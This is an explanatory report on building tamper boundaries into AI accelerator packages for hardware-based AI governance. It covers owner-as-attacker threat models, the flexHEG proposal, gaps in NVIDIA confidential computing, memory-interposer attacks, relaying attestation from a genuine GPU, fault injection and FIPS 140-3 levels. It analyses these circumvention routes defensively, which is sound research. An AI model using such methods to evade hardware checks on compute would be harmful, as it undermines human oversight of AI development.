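# Tamper Protection at the Package Level for AI Accelerators Built from Chiplets and On-Package Memory

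## The accelerator package and the idea of a tamper boundary

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. The best-known examples are the data-centre GPUs made by NVIDIA and AMD. Each accelerator consists of many separate pieces of silicon, called dies, assembled in one housing. This assembly is the package, though people often call it "the chip". Server makers solder or socket it onto a circuit board.

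Researchers in AI governance have proposed building rules into accelerator hardware. A chip might keep a trustworthy count of its computation, prove roughly where it is, or stop working when its licence runs out. These rules hold only as long as the people who run the chip cannot get at the circuits that enforce them. A tamper boundary is a closed surface meant to keep them out and to protect the secrets and trusted functions inside it from physical interference. Makers of cryptographic coprocessors, the small computers that guard keys for banks, have built such boundaries for decades, but those devices run far cooler than an AI accelerator and exchange far less data.

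An accelerator's compute dies and main memory already share one package, which makes the package an obvious candidate for the tamper boundary. Whether it can serve as one is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the package's physical structure.

### From the circuit board to the cooler

NVIDIA's 2026 GPU generation, Rubin, has the usual layers. The bottom layer is the substrate, a small and very dense circuit board with rows of metal contacts on its underside. All power, clock signals and data that the accelerator exchanges with the rest of the server pass through those contacts.

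The interposer is a thin layer on top of the substrate that wires the dies to one another and to the substrate. Some interposers are a single piece of silicon. Others are mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges only where two dies need dense wiring between them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, published before the launch, said Rubin would use the bridge type, with an interposer about four times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The interposer for Blackwell, the previous generation, was 3.3 times that area.

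The dies sit side by side on the interposer, an arrangement called a 2.5D package. They lie face down, and tiny solder bumps connect their wiring to the interposer. A polymer called underfill fills the gap around the bumps and holds everything in place. The other side of each die, its backside, is bare silicon and faces up towards the cooler.

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe two compute dies with a smaller input/output chiplet at each end. One chiplet handles the link to the CPU and the other handles NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Each compute die measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), which is close to the largest die a factory can make. A fast die-to-die link joins the two compute dies, and NVIDIA says the whole GPU has 336 billion transistors. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth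 memory (HBM) sit next to the compute dies. Each stack is made of memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Together the stacks hold 288 gigabytes. NVIDIA's target for their combined bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, although Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to reach closer to 20.

A metal lid covers the dies and spreads their heat. Rubin's lid has two parts, and a separate stiffener helps the lid keep the package from bending as it warms up. A film of liquid metal sits between the lid and the cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. A gold coating keeps the liquid metal from corroding the lid. Some other packages have no lid, and the cooler presses directly on the silicon. Rubin's two default power settings are 1,800 and 2,300 watts, so a package at full power gives off about as much heat as an electric kettle.

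Exact dimensions for Rubin are hard to find. Tom's Hardware looked at a demonstration board and could judge only that the heat spreader was about the size of Blackwell's. For an older AMD part, the MI300X, TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists 76.8 by 72.0 by 4.9 millimetres. That package covers about the same area as a playing card, and its outer surface, including the edges, is about 125 square centimetres.

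AMD stacks dies on top of each other as well as placing them side by side. Its MI355X has eight compute dies on two base dies and draws 1.4 kilowatts, as Converge Digest (2025) reported from the Hot Chips conference. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*, the compute dies are fused to the base dies, which connect sideways to each other and to memory stacks twelve dies high. AMD (2025) lists a memory interface 8,192 bits wide, and each stack of this memory type has 1,024 data lines, so there must be eight stacks. The package therefore has 96 memory dies and ten others, not counting the base die under each memory stack. A tamper boundary around it would enclose more than a hundred pieces of silicon from more than one manufacturer. The numbers are still rising. NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, has four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, according to Tom's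 Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*.

### The owner as the attacker

Most chip security protects the chip's owner, for example by stopping a thief from reading a stolen phone or a rival from copying a design. When hardware is used to enforce rules, the person with a motive to break the protection is the one who bought the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this a different kind of threat model, in which the users themselves could be attackers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to escape a regulation.

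A chip's owner is a difficult attacker to defend against, because owners have the chip in their own building for years and can buy more to practise on. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training through chips, treats it as generally understood among hardware security specialists that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine both signed firmware and attestation (a device's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs). Most commercial chips are not designed to withstand such access. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that NVIDIA, for instance, did not claim that its confidential computing feature was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

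A tamper boundary has to stop such an attacker from changing the chip as well as from reading its secrets. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a small signed file that permits one particular chip to do a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its memory, checks that the file contains its device number, and then runs a meter. An owner who could replace the stored key, freeze the meter or disconnect the circuit that slows the chip down could get around the licence without learning any secret. Attestation, by contrast, relies on a private signing key, and anyone who copies that key can sign false reports about what the chip has been doing.

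How strong the boundary must be also depends on how many devices an attacker has to open. Petrie and Aarne observe that a thief who wants the weights of an AI model may need to break only one device, while an owner who wants to escape licensing may have to modify thousands or even millions. The boundary must therefore stop the thief every time, but against the owner it may be enough that opening each chip takes a lot of money and time and sometimes destroys the chip.

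### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers sort protections by what happens when someone attacks them. A tamper-resistant package is costly to open. A tamper-evident one shows afterwards that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive one acts by itself at the moment of opening. (O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-respondent" for this last property. They also define "tamper-proof", but only relative to the skills and budget of the relevant attackers, so even that word does not promise a package that nobody could ever open.)

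An attacker might drill through the lid of an accelerator to reach the dies underneath. If the lid is only tamper-resistant, the drilling is slow, needs expensive equipment and may well wreck the silicon. But if the attacker gets through without damaging the chip, nothing else protects the dies, and the chip keeps working with its keys in place.

A tamper-evident lid might be easy to drill, but the attacker cannot repair the hole well enough to fool an inspector. The chip still works and the attacker may already have what they wanted, so the protection depends on someone inspecting the hardware. Shavit describes an inspector who visits the data centre, or has a sample of chips sent to a neutral site, then confirms each serial number and checks the hardware for damage. The hope is that most physical attacks leave marks that would be nearly impossible to hide.

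A tamper-responsive lid contains a sensor, such as a mesh of fine conductors. If a drill cuts one of them, the electrical resistance changes and a circuit erases the keys before the drill reaches a die. This deliberate erasure is called zeroization. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) places it at the mild end of a range of responses that extends to permanent self-destruction.

One package can combine these properties. Petrie and Aarne also describe a hybrid, an enclosure with a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device derives its key by measuring random manufacturing variation in the enclosure wall. Drilling changes the wall, so the next measurement gives the wrong key, and the correct key is lost without a circuit having to erase it.

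### The flexible guarantee proposal

The most detailed plan for putting a tamper boundary around AI accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the plan from an idea of David Dalrymple's. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

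The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary computer, ideally with an open-source design, that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. Guarantee processors on many accelerators can combine their information, which would let a developer prove that a training run stayed below some amount of computation without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The owner may use the device only to back up claims, but the firmware can also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs that lack certain safety features. Whoever has the authority to update the rules, whether the owner or a group of states, could require a firmware update every three months or so, and a chip that missed the update would stop working.

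The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, all of its memory and the guarantee processor. Tampering triggers the erasure of every secret inside, including the key that signs the claims. The designers may add a harsher response, such as blowing many microscopic fuses so the chip never runs again. They keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can set them off remotely.

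The enclosure's required strength depends on what the developer promises. If a developer only wants to prove what its accelerators did in the past, Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is sufficient, because large-scale tampering would be discovered. A promise about the future is harder to secure, since the owner could break the enclosure later and keep using the accelerator. In that case, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before an attacker can remove the rules.

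*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares flexHEG with an earlier design of Petrie's that spreads some 10,000 security blocks across the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use about half a percent of an NVIDIA H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but no single boundary protects them all. The guarantee processor in flexHEG is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure. Ansari classifies both designs as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG can work, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

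### Three adversary settings

Aarne, Fist and Withers say that how much protection a chip needs depends on which of three settings it is in. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are detected.

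Petrie and Aarne's own threat models suggest who these attackers might be. A company under domestic regulation would cheat covertly, if at all, and would involve few people, since any employee could become a whistleblower. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases of such cheating, involved dozens. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and it might also have helped design the enclosure and left a weakness to exploit later. A state that openly abandons a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then set up something like a production line to remove the mechanism from all its accelerators.

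Tamper evidence is useful against companies and states that cheat in secret, because both have something to lose from discovery. It does almost nothing against a state that has openly withdrawn from an agreement, since that state has already announced what inspectors would have found. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard is sensible for covert cheating, but open violations have to be handled through diplomacy. Yet Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where the most capable attackers are. Petrie and Aarne also concede that nation states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures,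 though the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

### Why the boundary might be the package

A secure enclosure could go around one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne give several reasons for making it small. A chip-scale enclosure has less surface to attack. The manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain, which leaves fewer places where someone could divert or alter the parts beforehand. Tampering with logic on the chip would probably take advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and deposit material at the scale of a chip's wiring. An attacker who opens a chip-scale enclosure also gets access to only one accelerator, while opening a larger enclosure could expose seventy-two.

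Maintenance is another reason to seal the package rather than the rack. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and the company traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians would have to open a sealed rack fairly often, or else leave the broken parts inside and rely on spares. They would not need to open a sealed package, because they replace a faulty one whole instead of repairing it in the data centre.

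The drawback is that only the manufacturer can do it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day the manufacturer starts work, to displace older machines at the frontier of AI development. Larger enclosures would be quicker to design and install. For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, outside the accelerator's package. They also warn that even a good chip-scale enclosure may need a larger one around it to keep tools away from the surface of the chip.

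The case for the package as the boundary comes down to five premises.

1. The secrets stay inside. Keys, trusted functions and whatever they depend on remain within the package, or leave it only in a form that is useless to an attacker.
2. Opening the package leads to detection, whichever side the attacker comes from.
3. Detection has an effect even without power. An owner can unplug the accelerator before starting work on it, and must still lose the secrets or the working chip.
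4. False alarms are rare. O'Gara and colleagues note that a small error rate per chip becomes a real operational problem in a cluster of thousands.
5. The pins offer no way around. A perfectly intact package still has contacts for power, clock signals, debugging and data, and an attacker must not be able to use them to extract a secret or skip a rule.

An enclosure that only has to be tamper-evident does not need the third premise, because its effect comes from the inspector rather than the chip. A promise about future use needs all five premises if it must hold against an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

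## What the package encloses and what leaves it

An accelerator needs connections outside its package to take commands from a CPU, exchange partial results with other accelerators, load firmware from a chip on the board and report its temperature to a management controller. The owner can physically access all of these connections, so sensitive data stays secret only if the accelerator encrypts it before it reaches the package's pins.

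NVIDIA already sells a feature, confidential computing, that does much of this. It lets a customer rent GPUs in the cloud without letting the cloud operator read the customer's data or model. NVIDIA introduced it with Hopper, the generation that preceded Blackwell and is best known for the H100. The customer's software runs on the CPU in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the operator. The GPU joins that virtual machine after proving its identity. NVIDIA designed the feature for cloud customers rather than regulators, but it is the best guide to what an accelerator package can keep inside.

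### What there is to protect

A model's weights stay in HBM for as long as the model is in use, and the GPU needs them there in readable form. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together the H100's largely undocumented security design by intercepting traffic between its drivers and hardware. They found that in confidential mode, most of the memory becomes a protected region that the host machine cannot read, while a small part stays open for exchanging encrypted data.

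The package also holds a private key that identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA burns it into fuses, microscopic links that the factory can set only once. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company destroys every other copy during manufacturing. Only one small security processor on the die can read the key. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports about its state. Changed firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. To protect its traffic, the H100 derives another 44 keys from a single secret that the GPU and its driver agree on at startup. It destroys these 44 keys when it resets.

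An accelerator's owner gains more from changing firmware state or a usage counter than from reading it. NVIDIA's descriptions of confidential computing don't include the kind of usage counter a licence would need, so a governance scheme would have to add one. The count can be public, but it must never go down, even if the owner cuts the power. If the accelerator kept the count in a memory chip on the circuit board, the owner could copy the contents in January and write them back in June. Encryption would not prevent this, because the accelerator itself encrypted the January copy and would accept it. The count has to be stored inside the package, in something that keeps its value without power and can change in only one direction, such as fuses. Otherwise, the accelerator has to fetch a fresh signed count from outside each time it starts.

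### What crosses the edge

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the protections for both generations. Public statements about Rubin describe broader protection. VentureBeat reported that the rack-sized Vera Rubin system encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. The table assumes confidential mode is on.

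| What crosses | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and data to and from the CPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack |
| Firmware loaded from outside | Signed by NVIDIA | Signed by NVIDIA | No detail in NVIDIA's overview |
| Management bus | Restricted to health data | Restricted to health data | No detail in NVIDIA's overview |
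| Power | Nothing to encrypt | Nothing to encrypt | Nothing to encrypt |

On Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, the CPU encrypts each message and puts it in an open area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. The cipher attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also keep their own count of messages, so they can reject an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

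Gu and colleagues checked how complete this protection is on an H100. The GPU and driver encrypted the contents of commands but little of the bookkeeping around them. A hostile host could see which queue entries were active and could alter the pointers to the next command, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a large transfer took revealed something about its size. The signals to the driver that the GPU has finished erasing memory were unprotected. The researchers could not assess the path that carries most user data, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. They also read all 4.2 million register locations that the GPU exposes over PCIe. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned a nonzero value, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The researchers did not obtain a key through any of these gaps.

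The encryption also slows the machine down. Verma and Drean (2026), whose company, Tinfoil, sells confidential hosting, measured the effect on Hopper and Blackwell machines in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* On a Blackwell B300, launching one piece of work took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and the fastest route for data into the GPU fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Training ran 18 to 32% slower. The delay between words of generated text grew by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, and more than doubled in the worst case without such software. These figures include the effect of encrypting the CPU's own memory. If a regulator required an owner to keep confidential mode on, the owner would face these slowdowns all the time. Blackwell's hardware also supports a faster method that encrypts the PCIe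 link itself and needs no bounce buffer, but Linux gained only initial support for it in February 2026.

The generations differ most in how they protect NVLink traffic. Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns eight GPUs and their four switches to one virtual machine, and anyone who can tap the links between them can read the traffic. When a model is too big for one GPU, that traffic includes partial results for every word the model produces. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, but NVIDIA's August 2025 software release still limited each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell to one GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Verma and Drean were running eight together.

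The GPU loads firmware from outside the package every time it starts. Some of it comes with the driver and passes through unprotected system memory. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running any of it, starting from code built permanently into the die. On some boards, a separate security controller outside the package also checks the first stage, but the GPU repeats the check, so replacing the controller should gain an attacker little.

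The setting that turns confidential mode on is also stored outside the package, in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The host can switch the mode off and reset the GPU. A remote party that asked for an attestation report would notice, but the GPU would go on computing. This is acceptable for a privacy feature, because the customer wants to keep it on, but a mechanism that enforces rules cannot have a setting on the circuit board that turns it off.

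NVIDIA protects the management bus by restricting access to it. Most servers have a small separate computer with its own network connection, through which technicians can reach nearly everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU closes every path from that computer to customer data, reports only anonymous health readings, and disables its debugging port. An attacker can use the power and clock pins, which carry no data, to cause errors inside the chip.

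### Which attacks NVIDIA tries to stop

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks into basic and sophisticated. Confidential computing is meant to stop basic attacks, such as those that use a bus interposer, a device that an attacker inserts into a connection to record or alter its traffic. (The interposer inside the package is a different component.) Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope.

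Gu and colleagues describe the assumed attacker in more detail. This attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, reflash the GPU's firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of the server. They exclude attacks that open the package to probe its internal wiring or its HBM, on the grounds that modern GPUs have many layers, dense wiring and protective coverings, which make such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

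That assumption is sensible for a cloud, where an operator who wrecks a GPU while trying to read one customer's data loses both the GPU and the data. It is less reassuring when the attacker owns thousands of GPUs, can spare some of them to learn on, and wants a key that stays in the fuses after the power is off. Gu and colleagues offer the assumption as an engineering judgement and did not test it by trying to open a package.

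Excluding denial of service from the threat model matters more in governance than in cloud computing. If a cloud operator halts a customer's job, the customer loses time but no secrets. In governance, an attacker may only need to cut the accelerator off from the outside world, so that new rules can't reach it. Permissions that expire unless renewed, like the regular firmware updates in the flexHEG proposal, address this fairly well, because an accelerator that receives no renewal eventually stops.

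The largest difference is who holds the keys that encrypt the traffic. In the cloud, the customer holds them and the operator is the adversary. A company that runs its own models on its own accelerators is both customer and operator. Its driver negotiates the session keys, so encrypting PCIe hides nothing from the company. The encryption still protects a developer's weights from a company that only hosts them. But stopping an owner from escaping a rule depends on protecting the identity key, the firmware state and the counter, and PCIe encryption does little to protect any of them.

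### Does any generation encrypt HBM?

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which lets the GPU use it at full speed. NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against common physical tools such as bus interposers. Verma and Drean describe the general rule of confidential computing as encrypting everything that leaves the die. The H100's HBM is an exception, since the memory stacks are separate dies and data travels to them unencrypted. In practice, NVIDIA already treats the package as its security boundary.

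Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100 introduces HBM encryption. They cite no source for this and could not test it because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, who ran Blackwell in confidential mode, write that its HBM is unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, also write that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell controls who can read HBM but leaves the stored data in plaintext. They argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much.

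Speed tests cannot establish whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA attributes Blackwell's slowdown in confidential mode to launching work and moving data from the CPU. It does not mention memory, which is consistent with unencrypted HBM, but good encryption hardware can have almost no effect on a benchmark. For each small exchange between GPUs, Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink, and nearly the same delay, 9 to 13 microseconds, on Hopper, which does not.

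In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, has no such statement. This suggests that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM traffic, since NVIDIA would probably not advertise memory encryption on one product and omit it for the more expensive one if both had it.

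HBM on Blackwell's data-centre GPUs therefore very probably holds plaintext. Whether Rubin encrypts its HBM is uncertain. NVIDIA says that confidential computing on Rubin "protects" memory, which could mean either encryption or access control. Vera Rubin reportedly encrypts every bus, but that may not include the connections to HBM inside the package.

If HBM holds the weights in plaintext, they stay secret only if nobody reaches the wiring between the compute dies and the memory stacks. Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy in software that shuffles the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They describe the aim as making the attack harder, and the method fails against anyone who can read the map of where the weights are stored.

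### Memory outside the package

Ordinary server memory, by comparison, comes in modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board. CPUs with confidential computing encrypt what a confidential virtual machine stores there, but in 2025 three academic projects got around that encryption with bus interposers fitted between the module and the socket.

Battering RAM, from a team led at KU Leuven in Belgium, attacked DDR4 memory with a board costing about $50. The board behaved normally during startup, then redirected memory addresses so that the CPU read and wrote encrypted data at locations the attacker chose. The attack worked against both Intel's and AMD's protections. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic. The CPU always encrypted the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover the key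 that an Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, extended the approach to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

NVIDIA's stated goals include preventing data leaks through bus interposers on DDR memory. But it relies on CPU makers to encrypt that memory, so a weakness in their encryption is also a weakness in the GPU's confidential mode.

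Nobody could slip a similar board between a GPU and its HBM, because there is no socket and each stack has more than a thousand data lines running beneath the dies. So far, encrypted memory outside the package has proved easier to attack than plaintext memory inside it appears to be, though researchers have attacked the memory outside and mostly only reasoned about the memory inside. The comparison still suggests that encrypting HBM would not be enough if the encryption had the same flaws as the CPUs', because an attacker who reached the wires could look for the same repetitions.

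### Borrowing a genuine accelerator's report

An attacker can also misuse the package's signed reports without tampering with the package itself. To check a GPU, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The GPU includes the number in a report on its firmware and configuration and signs the report with its attestation key. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The random number proves that the report is new, but not which building the GPU is in or that this same GPU will do the work.

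In NVIDIA's design, the confidential virtual machine links the attestation report to the GPU that receives the data. Software inside the virtual machine checks the report and shares session keys with the same GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. An attacker who controls the virtual machine, or can forge the CPU's proof that it is genuine, can have a healthy GPU answer the verifier's challenge while a different, unprotected GPU does the work. The verifier then receives a valid report from a real GPU, and sensors in that GPU's package would not react because nobody has touched the package.

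The attacks on server memory make this a practical concern because they recover the keys used to attest the CPU. TEE.fail reports that the stolen CPU keys were enough to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing too, without any attack on the GPU.

An owner who answers to a regulator may not need to steal anything, because the owner owns the virtual machine. A regulator who wants to know what an accelerator did therefore needs a statement about that work made inside the accelerator's boundary. The guarantee processor in flexHEG would supply one. Even an honest statement from one accelerator gives no information about accelerators the owner has not declared.

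### What one broken package is worth

If every device has its own identity key, an attacker who opens a package and reads the key can impersonate that one GPU in any number of places at once. Software that holds the key can also sign reports about firmware that is not running. A developer who sends weights to any machine with a valid report would send them to the impostor. This is one reason a thief may need to break only one device, even though developers often split large models across several GPUs and no single package holds all the weights.

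NVIDIA can revoke one GPU's certificate without affecting the others, but somebody has to notice the theft first. One sign would be the same identity appearing in two places, which only a verifier who sees reports from both would catch. Nertney also warns that isolated sites, which check reports locally, may use out-of-date information about revoked certificates.

An owner who wants to escape a usage limit has to open each accelerator separately, but later attempts should be cheaper because a team that has ruined several packages learns where the sensors are and which step does the damage.

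A secret shared by every chip would be much more valuable. If all accelerators of one model used the same secret key to check licences, an attacker who opened one could write licences for all of them, and the manufacturer would have to change the key in every chip already sold. Designers can avoid this with public-key signatures, where the chip needs only a public key to check a licence and the private key that creates licences never enters the package. The licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe and NVIDIA's firmware signing both work this way.

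NVIDIA began encrypting GPU firmware with the T4, an earlier data-centre GPU, to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. Each chip must hold a key to decrypt the firmware. If a manufacturer gives every chip the same key so that one firmware file works on all of them, an attacker who breaks into one package can read the firmware of the whole product line. The attacker still cannot sign a modified version, but can look for a bug to exploit through the ordinary pins of every other chip, without opening another package.

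## What FIPS 140-3 would ask of an accelerator package

FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest existing thing to a specification for a tamper boundary. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data, sign messages and store secret keys. The standard applies to federal agencies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Independent laboratories test each module, then a joint US and Canadian programme reviews their reports and issues certificates.

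FIPS 140-3 has few technical requirements of its own. Under the notice that adopted it (Federal Register, 2019), the requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and the test methods from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759. The third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), was published in February 2025. But NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, a page last updated in November 2025, still lists the 2012 edition with a 2015 correction, so that edition applies to US certificates.

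The standard sets four levels in each of 11 areas, one of which is physical security. A module's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any area, so a product can be stronger physically than its overall level suggests. In NIST's list of active certificates, for example, several key stores in Apple's processors are labeled Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The vendor sets the module's boundary, and the certificate covers only what is inside it.

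### Single chip or several?

The physical requirements depend on which of three forms a module takes. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smart card. A multiple-chip embedded module, such as an expansion card, has two or more connected chips and sits inside a larger product that may offer no protection. A multiple-chip standalone module, such as an encrypting router, also has several chips but has its own protective enclosure.

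An accelerator package fits the multiple-chip embedded form best. It contains many dies from more than one manufacturer, an attacker could target the wiring between them, and it works only on a circuit board that the owner controls. It could arguably be called a single chip, since server makers buy it as one component and cannot repair anything inside. Axiado, a maker of security chips, may set a precedent with its system-in-package (several dies in one housing), which has been under test since April 2026, according to NIST's *IUT List*.

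Whether a module is classified as single-chip or multiple-chip embedded matters most at Level 4, the highest physical security level. A single-chip module can reach Level 4 with a hard coating that would probably destroy the chip if an attacker pried it off or dissolved it, but a multiple-chip embedded module needs an envelope that detects tampering and a circuit that erases the keys. If a laboratory treated an accelerator package as a single chip, the package could therefore reach Level 4 without any tamper sensors.

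A vendor can also draw the boundary around one block inside a die. NIST's list includes several such "sub-chip" modules, from Micron, Kioxia and Samsung among others. NVIDIA could certify a GPU's security processor this way, but the certificate would not cover the HBM, the interposer or most of the compute die. The module has to be the whole package if its boundary is to serve as a tamper boundary for governance.

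### The four physical levels

For a multiple-chip embedded module, the 2012 edition's main physical requirements are as follows. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Enclosure | Voltage and temperature | Induced faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with ordinary protective coatings | No requirement | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque coating or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering | No requirement | No requirement |
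| 3 | Hard coating or strong enclosure that an attacker would probably wreck the module by removing | Protective circuits, or a laboratory test at extremes | No requirement |
| 4 | Envelope that detects intrusion, with immediate erasure of keys | Protective circuits | Documented protection |

The protective circuits measure the module's voltage and temperature. If either leaves the normal range, they must shut the module down or erase its keys. At Level 3, the vendor can omit these circuits and instead have a laboratory test the module from −100 to +200°C to confirm that it shuts down or erases its keys before the conditions compromise its security.

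The Level 4 envelope has to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding, burning, melting and dissolving. One of the standard's examples is a flexible printed circuit with a conductor that winds back and forth across it, a simple kind of mesh. The response circuit must monitor the envelope continuously while the module contains unencrypted secrets.

Level 4 also requires protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's supply, clock or surroundings to cause an error the attacker can exploit. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a voltage disturbance that makes a device accept firmware without a valid signature. The vendor must document its countermeasures and how it measures their effect.

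### Two accelerators against the levels

NVIDIA's Rubin has a metal lid, and the version of its H100 for large servers does not. Both should meet Level 1, as would any commercial chip of reasonable quality.

Rubin's lid is opaque, which helps at Level 2, but it is poor evidence of tampering if an attacker can remove it and glue it back. NVIDIA would need an adhesive or seal that changes visibly when disturbed and survives years of heating and cooling. Inspectors would also have to remove the cold plate and clean off the liquid metal to see the lid.

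The H100 has no lid to inspect, and technicians remove coolers for legitimate reasons, so evidence of tampering has to come from marks on the silicon and the resin around it. The backs of the dies meet the standard's opacity test, but that test covers only visible light, and silicon is partly transparent to near-infrared.

The H100 already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, dated 28 July 2026. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the process, gives the overall level as 2, so the physical level must be at least 2. This is encouraging, but Level 2 requires no response to an attack, and what the certificate covers depends on where NVIDIA drew the boundary. The certificate also came about four years after the H100 went on sale, when NVIDIA had already introduced two newer generations. A regulator who required a certificate before sale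 would need a much faster process. NVIDIA's next certificate, in November 2026, was for a module in Vera, the CPU that accompanies Rubin.

Neither package would likely pass Level 3 as built. Rubin's lid is designed to spread heat and limit bending, not to destroy the dies when someone removes it. PC enthusiasts regularly remove processor lids without harming the chip, and a well-equipped laboratory could be far more careful. NVIDIA could bond the lid so firmly that removing it would tear the dies, but a stiffer bond would also put more stress on the package as it warms up.

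A hard coating over the H100's dies would make them too hot. The temperature difference across a coating is the power times the thickness, divided by the thermal conductivity times the area. The H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its compute die measures 814 square millimetres. With 0.1 millimetres of an epoxy that conducts 1 watt per metre per degree, the result is

700 × 0.0001 ÷ (1 × 0.000814) ≈ 86°C.

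The true figure would be somewhat lower because the memory stacks produce part of the heat, but it would still use up nearly all the temperature range available for cooling. NVIDIA could coat only the gaps and edges and count the silicon as the hard surface. However, failure analysis laboratories routinely grind silicon thinner and keep the chip working, so NVIDIA would have difficulty arguing that grinding will probably destroy the chip.

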